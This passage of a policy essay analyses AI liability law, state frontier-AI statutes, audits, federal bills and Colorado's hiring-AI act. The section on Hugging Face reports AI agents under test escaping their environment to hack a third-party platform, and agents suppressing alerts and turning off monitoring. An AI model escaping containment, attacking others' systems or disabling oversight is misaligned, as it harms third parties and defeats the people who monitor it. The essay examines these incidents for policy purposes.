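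Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. A regulator can order only the precautions it knows about, whereas a developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to look for new ones. This is Shavell's argument about who knows more, and it is persuasive for frontier AI because the companies know their models better than anyone else does. The argument works best for harms of up to a few billion dollars. Van der Merwe et al. are right that something other than liability is needed for a disaster that gives no warning.

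Ramakrishnan also wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. RAND is a US research organisation that advises governments. The report explains existing law to developers and officials, and covers models that people use to do harm as well as models that do harm themselves. Claims over misuse are harder to win, because the developer can blame the criminal, as OpenAI does in the Florida State University case. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a later discussion in which participants named courts as only one of six tools for making AI safe. The others included rules for particular industries and *sandboxes*, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

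### What three states require of frontier developers

State legislators have mostly chosen rules that apply before harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that California, New York and Illinois now share. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois House passed that state's law, SB 315, by 110 votes to none. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

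The heaviest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects the model from theft. Each company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report serious incidents to the state.

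| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation |

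A developer writes its own framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by banning developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed this ban.

From January 2027, the Illinois law bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's name, addresses and main owners. The state doesn't examine the model, so the requirement is closer to registration than to approval.

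### What the Illinois auditor must conclude

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying on what developers report about themselves. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, describe and explain any important departures from it, and give any recommendations for improvement. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The signed report must explain the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

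The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe, so a developer could pass the audit even if it set its threshold for danger so high that no model would reach it. The law requires the framework to explain how the company takes account of national and international standards, so such a high threshold might embarrass the company, but no official has to reject the framework.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of documents the developer published. The law doesn't expressly entitle her to query or inspect a model. The developer can make her read documents on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets that a foreign government might want to steal, but they make it harder for her to check one document against another. Such an audit could provide less evidence than the lowest of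 the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, because even that level includes testing a system directly.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. In Gujarat, by contrast, the factories didn't choose their auditors, and the auditors' pay came from a central fund.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe what it removed and why. It can leave the same passages out of the copy it sends to the state. Officials may therefore know that the auditor found a problem but be unable to read the details unless they use other legal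 powers to get them.

The state can seek civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.6% of a year's revenue. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law creates no private right of action, so an injured person can't sue under it and would have to bring an ordinary tort claim. A critical audit report might be useful evidence in that claim.

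### Voluntary verifiers and a register of auditors

Other state measures concern who checks AI systems. California's SB 813 provides for independent organisations that verify AI systems for developers who choose to use them. The original bill also offered verified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 creates a California register of AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 also takes up the idea of independent verification organisations.

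A register could help a developer find the competent auditor that Illinois will require, and make it easier to notice auditors who repeatedly do bad work. But neither a register nor a voluntary verifier can make a company get an audit it doesn't want.

Under these state measures, a developer that has filed the required documents can release a model in California, New York, Illinois or Virginia without first getting an official to approve it as safe.

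### Bills that would let the government block a model

Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous advanced AI models. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. States could keep stronger laws. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

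Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the government could block a model, but developers would have no binding federal safety standards to meet. A developer could release its model unless officials blocked it in time.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the clearest attempt in Congress to combine inspection with liability like Weil's. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

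A legal gate would at least be more open than the informal federal testing that Ball and Conner describe, because Congress would have to say who decides and on what authority. But it couldn't rule out rare disasters. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, showing that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials, and a model's release can't be repeated that many times. The regulator would instead have to judge what the model could do, how good its safeguards were and how likely someone was to get around them.

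### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers voluntarily gave evaluators more access than Illinois will require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom US bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

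OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on topics it has agreed with OpenAI. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI meets one of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions by hosting several organisations, but its right to redact reports fits less well with the Forum's demand that evaluators keep full editorial control. Delays also matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful once millions of people are using it.

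The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they work for an agency that can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement. The SAFE AI Act would require evaluators to be present and put the government in charge of them.

### What earlier checks missed at Hugging Face

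In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI linked the attack to its tests only after Hugging Face had stopped it.

The incident is awkward for supporters of approval before release, because OpenAI hadn't released these models and was running the kind of test that a regulator would want to see before approving one. OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards during such experiments, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Testers have good reason to do this, since they want to know the worst a model can do. But tests run this way can be dangerous, and a rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent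 harm from them. The rule would have to cover what a developer does between training and deployment, in the terms that Gillis and colleagues use.

The state laws partly cover this stage. SB 315 requires a developer's framework to cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But the duty to report incidents might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. Under the definition in SB 315, which closely follows California's, an incident normally counts only if it kills or injures someone or does catastrophic damage. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in met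 none of these conditions. A law meant to give early warning of disasters should plainly cover such an event.

An audit might have done more. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. A check for compliance with a company's framework is meant to find such failures. But an auditor who comes once a year could easily miss a problem that develops over a few weeks. An evaluator working inside the company would have a better chance of finding it, if the agreed scope of her work included the security of the tests.

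She would also need to see more than the company's automated alarms. METR testified that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

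### What California wants from the court

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He argues that the company's testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that endangers or interferes with the community, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, also reports a claim for monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties instead.

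The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and 80 violations would cost at most $200,000. If the court instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety, the total could be very large. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

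The lawsuit is encouraging for supporters of action after harm. Bonta filed it under laws much older than AI, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. He doesn't have to show that anyone died, and he can act for people who haven't been harmed yet. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but those may be a tiny fraction of what a similar attack on a hospital system might cost. The break-in is close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, although California is asking for changes in conduct instead of punitive damages based on a disaster that might have happened.

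The threat of liability also failed to deter the break-in, as OpenAI was already liable in July for careless damage to other people's property. Bonta has had trouble getting evidence too, and complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state attorney general can't easily find out what happened inside the company, a private claimant would have even less chance. Detailed test records or an independent auditor's report would have helped Bonta.

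OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, had strengthened its safeguards, and was cooperating with the attorney general. If other labs have the same problem, that is a reason for a rule that covers all of them, because a court order would bind only OpenAI.

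No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims. If he wins, a judge will have to decide how securely a frontier developer must contain its models during tests and how closely people must watch them. SB 53 leaves both decisions to the developer.

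## Whether passing an audit should protect a developer from lawsuits

A frontier developer that passes the yearly audits Illinois will require may expect a judge to take them into account if somebody sues. Legislators can tell courts how much weight to give a passed audit, from none at all to enough to end the case.

### What a passed audit can do in court

Suppose a law makes the CV vendor get its tool audited, the tool passes, and a rejected applicant sues the vendor anyway.

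| Effect of the audit | What happens to her claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | It fails, however good her evidence is | From 1996 to 2024, Michigan barred most product liability claims over drugs that the FDA had approved |
| Presumption of care | She loses unless she proves that the vendor was careless despite the audit | Texas presumes that a drug's warnings were adequate if the FDA approved them |
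| Evidence | The court weighs the audit with everything else | The usual US rule in negligence and product liability cases |
| Irrelevant | The court decides without considering the audit | Pennsylvania courts keep evidence of compliance with industry standards out of strict liability cases over a product's design |

In a negligence case, the applicant has to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption mainly forces her to bring stronger evidence.

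US courts give more weight to a company's breach of a safety rule than to its compliance with one. Under *negligence per se*, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm she suffered. The EU's new product liability directive similarly presumes that a product is defective if it breaks such a rule. In US courts, obeying the statute is only evidence of care, because legislators usually write safety rules as minimums and a company may know of a danger that the rule doesn't cover. Few companies would do more than the minimum if compliance were a complete defense.

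In a disparate-impact case, a presumption of care wouldn't help the vendor, because a careful company can still sell a tool that causes an unjustified disparity. Only a full defence would protect the vendor, and a state can't create a defence to a federal claim under Title VII.

### The case for a shield

Protection from lawsuits can make a firm more careful if the audit's standard is high enough. In the earlier example of an unpredictable court, proper care was best for society, but the firm chose basic care, which had an expected cost to the firm of €2.65 million. If passing an audit for proper care protected the firm from lawsuits, proper care would cost it exactly €2 million. The firm would switch to proper care, and the total cost to society would fall from €4 million to €3.5 million.

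The prospect of protection from lawsuits also gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits. Without that protection, a vendor that pays for an audit gains some good publicity if it passes but creates evidence against itself if it fails. Certainty about liability is worth most to small companies, such as the developer for which one lawsuit would cost a fifth of a year's revenue.

The result is much worse if the audit checks only for basic care. The firm can then buy complete protection from lawsuits for €1 million and has no reason to spend more, so the total cost to society stays at €4 million. In the earlier example, a law that required basic care but still let people sue did better. The firm expected courts to demand more than basic care, so its expected cost was €3.75 million with basic care and €3.25 million with proper care, and it chose proper care. A legislature that offers a full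 defence therefore has to set the standard at the level of care it wants, which is much harder than setting a minimum. Even with the right standard, the people who suffer the remaining €1.5 million of expected harm get no compensation.

### What happens when the audit is weak

A court should give a passed audit more weight if a bad system would probably have failed it. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the CV tool is biased. A good audit passes 95% of fair tools and catches 90% of biased ones, so after a pass she should lower her estimate to about 10%. A weak audit also passes 95% of fair tools but catches only 20% of biased ones, so after a pass her estimate should still be about 46%. If passing an audit were a full defence, either pass would end the case, even though a judge who treated audits as evidence could give the weak one less weight.

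Many of the audits described so far are closer to the weak one. An auditor in New York used randomly generated scores, and the Illinois auditor won't have to decide whether a developer's models are safe. If such audits blocked lawsuits, a developer could choose its own auditor, pass, and escape the main check it doesn't control. Lenient auditors would also become more valuable, since passing their audits could save a client millions.

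A legislature could reduce these risks by offering only a presumption, and by withdrawing it from any company that misled its auditor, knew of a problem the audit had missed, or had since changed the system substantially. But claimants would need access to the company's records to show any of this.

### Approved and cleared medical devices

US law gives medical device manufacturers stronger protection from lawsuits when their devices have had a deeper review. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones. Lawyers call this overriding of state law by federal law *pre-emption*. The riskiest new devices need *premarket approval*, for which the manufacturer must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Many others need only *510(k) clearance*, for which the manufacturer must show that the device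 is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its lighter review process. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead because the agency had checked only that the pacemaker resembled older ones and hadn't required any particular design.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The Court blocked his claims that Medtronic had designed and labelled the catheter badly, because the device had premarket approval. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each one for clearance. Few devices earned the stronger protection that came with approval. In 2005 the agency cleared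 3,148 devices and approved 32.

Even after full approval, a patient can sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's own requirements, but under a 2001 ruling she can't sue it for deceiving the agency. The protection can also cover changes to a device. In 2004 the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, as a change to a device it had already approved. Medtronic stopped selling them in 2007 because some had fractured. Federal courts then dismissed patients' claims under *Riegel*, although Medtronic later agreed to settle.

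By this standard, few AI developers deserve a full defence. When the CV vendor assesses its own tool under the EU AI Act, the tool might not get even 20 hours of outside review. The approval that Tutt proposed, or that Schiff's MONITOR Act would require, might be thorough enough to justify a full defence. Even then, the Sprint Fidelis cases are a reason for caution, because AI developers change their systems far more often than device makers do.

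### California's abandoned shield

California's SB 813, as introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have protected developers of certified AI systems in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify the systems. These bodies would have depended on developers for business, a weakness that the Institute for Law and AI has criticised in such schemes.

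By July 2026 the protection from lawsuits was gone. A likely reason is that California had no agreed standards for certification. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit AI, what standards they must apply and how to keep them independent. Business groups had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing a related bill. These are good reasons not to require audits yet, and even stronger reasons not to let an audit block a lawsuit.

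The committee instead proposed that an audit under the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court would treat the audit as evidence, but the result alone wouldn't decide whether the company was liable, even if it had failed to meet a standard.

### Why companies may prefer not to look

If applicants can use an audit in court, a company may decide not to have one. Suppose an employer has used the CV tool for a year and sees a 20% chance that it is biased. A successful claim would cost €2 million. If the tool is biased, applicants have a 5% chance of proving it without test results and a 50% chance with them. Without a test, the employer's expected cost is

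0.2 × 0.05 × €2 million = €20,000

If the employer pays €30,000 for a test, its expected cost of claims rises to €200,000, and the total to €230,000. Test results can also show that the employer knew about the bias. If it kept using the tool, applicants could argue that it was discriminating intentionally, and US courts can award additional damages for intentional discrimination.

Correcting the problem has its own legal risk. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam and then threw out the results because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who had done well, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable to those who had done worse. But the Court said that employers may consider how to make a test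 fair before they give it. A vendor is therefore safer if it tests and corrects its tool before anyone applies, which favours checks before deployment.

One remedy is to keep a company's own tests out of court. Since a 1970 case about a hospital's review of a patient's death, some US judges have recognised a *self-critical analysis privilege*, but most federal appeals courts haven't adopted it. Many companies ask their lawyers to commission tests instead, because the law protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. That protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a job applicant's expert could still calculate selection rates from the employer's records.

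In 1996, Congress created a privilege that lets lenders keep the results of voluntary discrimination tests confidential if they correct any likely violations they find. The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, and not statistics from existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring would protect an employer that ran pairs of invented CVs through the tool, but not one that calculated the impact ratio for its real applicants.

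Since 2018, employers in Massachusetts have had a defence under the state's equal pay law if they have reviewed their pay for sex discrimination in good faith within the past three years and can show reasonable progress in closing any gaps. This gives them a reason to review their pay and act on the results. But the defence can also defeat the claim of a woman who is still underpaid when she sues.

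A privilege alone wouldn't give the employer in the example enough reason to test. If nobody could use the results, its total cost would be €50,000 a year with testing, compared with €20,000 without it. Even if yearly tests prevented every later claim, the employer would spend €30,000 a year to save €20,000. But if applicants had a 40% chance of proving bias without the employer's tests, its expected claims would be €160,000 a year, and testing would save more than it cost. Legal protection for companies that test works best when claimants have other ways to prove their case.

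### What Colorado's 2024 act offered

Colorado's first AI act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. If a developer met the act's requirements, courts had to presume that it had used reasonable care. Deployers got a similar presumption.

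The presumption applied only in suits brought by the attorney general, who could rebut it. It wouldn't have stopped a rejected applicant from suing under discrimination law. Such a modest reward seems right for assessments that companies would mostly have written themselves. The attorney general was also better able than an applicant to rebut a presumption, because he could demand a company's documents.

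The act partly addressed companies' reluctance to look for problems. A company had a defence if it followed a recognised risk framework and took specified steps to discover and correct violations. Under the text that BSA marked up with its proposed changes, using a system solely to test it for discrimination didn't count as discrimination. However, companies had to tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered, so a nervous employer might have chosen tests that were unlikely to find much.

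### Why Colorado replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act despite worrying about its effect on the technology industry and objecting that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. Technology companies and business groups also pressed for changes. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the legislature tried twice to amend the act but only managed to delay it until 30 June 2026. Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word.

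Federal pressure grew while the group was meeting. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Colorado act, claiming it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department asked to join the case. xAI's lawsuit may have helped the new bill pass, but it couldn't have shaped the bill's contents, because the working group had published its proposal a month before the suit.

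The pressure continued after the repeal. The plaintiffs said they might extend the lawsuit to the new act. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the repealed Colorado law.

### What applies from January 2027

The new act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops both the duty to assess and the legal protection that came with it.

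| | 2024 act, repealed before it applied | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Only existing discrimination law |
| Risk programme and yearly assessment | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Reporting discovered discrimination | Required | Not required |
| Effect of compliance | Presumption of care if the attorney general sues | No defence to a violation of any other law |

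An employer must tell applicants before it uses the CV tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it. She can then ask for the tool's name and version, who developed it, what types of personal data it used and where that data came from. She can also ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, such as her CV, and can't simply defer to the ranking.

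The vendor must tell the employer what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. Both companies must keep compliance records for three years, and the vendor's must include version numbers and lists of changes. This information is less than an applicant needs to prove causation. She can learn which version ranked her, but the act doesn't expressly require the vendor to keep a working copy that her expert could test.

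If a plaintiff wins a discrimination case under Colorado law, the court must divide the fault between the vendor and the employer. If it awards her $100,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault, the vendor owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, she may not be able to collect its share, because the act doesn't make either company liable for the other's share unless existing law already does. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to.

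The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for discrimination the other caused. A vendor couldn't use its standard terms to pass its 60% on to the employer, the practice that worried the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Either company can still buy insurance.

The rule that compliance is no defence makes sense for these duties. An employer can send every notice on time and still use a biased tool, so a court could learn almost nothing about discrimination from the employer's compliance.

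Applicants can't sue over a missing notice, because only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the company 60 days to correct it, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the year to June 2027, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work, based on two-fifths of one employee's time. New York's experience suggests that funding won't be enough to find employers that ignore the law.

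### The attorney general's rules

Attorney General Phil Weiser must adopt rules on the explanations and the applicant's rights by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. He published a first draft on 11 August, and Byte Back (2026) reported that it would extend duties to "midstream" developers. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

The rules matter most for deciding which tools the act covers. The act applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision, and the August draft offered two tests for this. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the choice between them would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered.

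According to Crenshaw, the October draft would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about the applicant and the outcome matched it. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption would still apply to a recruiter who reached the same conclusion as the tool on her own. He is right, but it is reasonable to make the employer explain, because only the employer knows how its recruiter reached her decision. New York's weight test, by contrast, lets employers exempt themselves without giving any explanation.

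The October draft would also let a rejected applicant see her final rank or score. The US Chamber of Commerce fears that this could expose how proprietary models work, and wants employers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. The score would be useful evidence for the applicant, especially if many rejected applicants compared theirs.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US digital rights group, says it testified at the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which may reassure businesses but doesn't bind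 him.

### Whether companies will keep testing

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the new act for removing the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also objects that many organisations likely to use automated decisions are exempt, and that people can't sue over violations of their new rights.

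The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that companies may keep testing their tools and managing risks because they can no longer use contracts to pass on liability for discrimination and would want records showing that they took reasonable care. Goodwin advises companies on this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in the prediction, but its reasoning is sound, though limited.

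Reasonable care isn't a defence to a disparate-impact claim, so a vendor with good test records might still lose to an applicant, but the records could reduce its share of the damages. The court divides damages by fault, so a vendor that had tested its tool and warned the employer about the tool's limits could argue that the employer should pay most of the award. The employer has the same incentive to show that it monitored the tool.

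All of this depends on applicants winning cases, or on companies fearing that they might. Under the act, applicants learn that software was involved and who made it. But they don't get the group selection rates they need to show a disparate impact, and the act that would have made employers check for discrimination every year is gone. Companies that expect few successful claims will save money by not testing, as in the example of the employer with the €30,000 test. Companies that do test have the most reason to do so before the tool goes into use, when they can correct a problem before it harms anyone.
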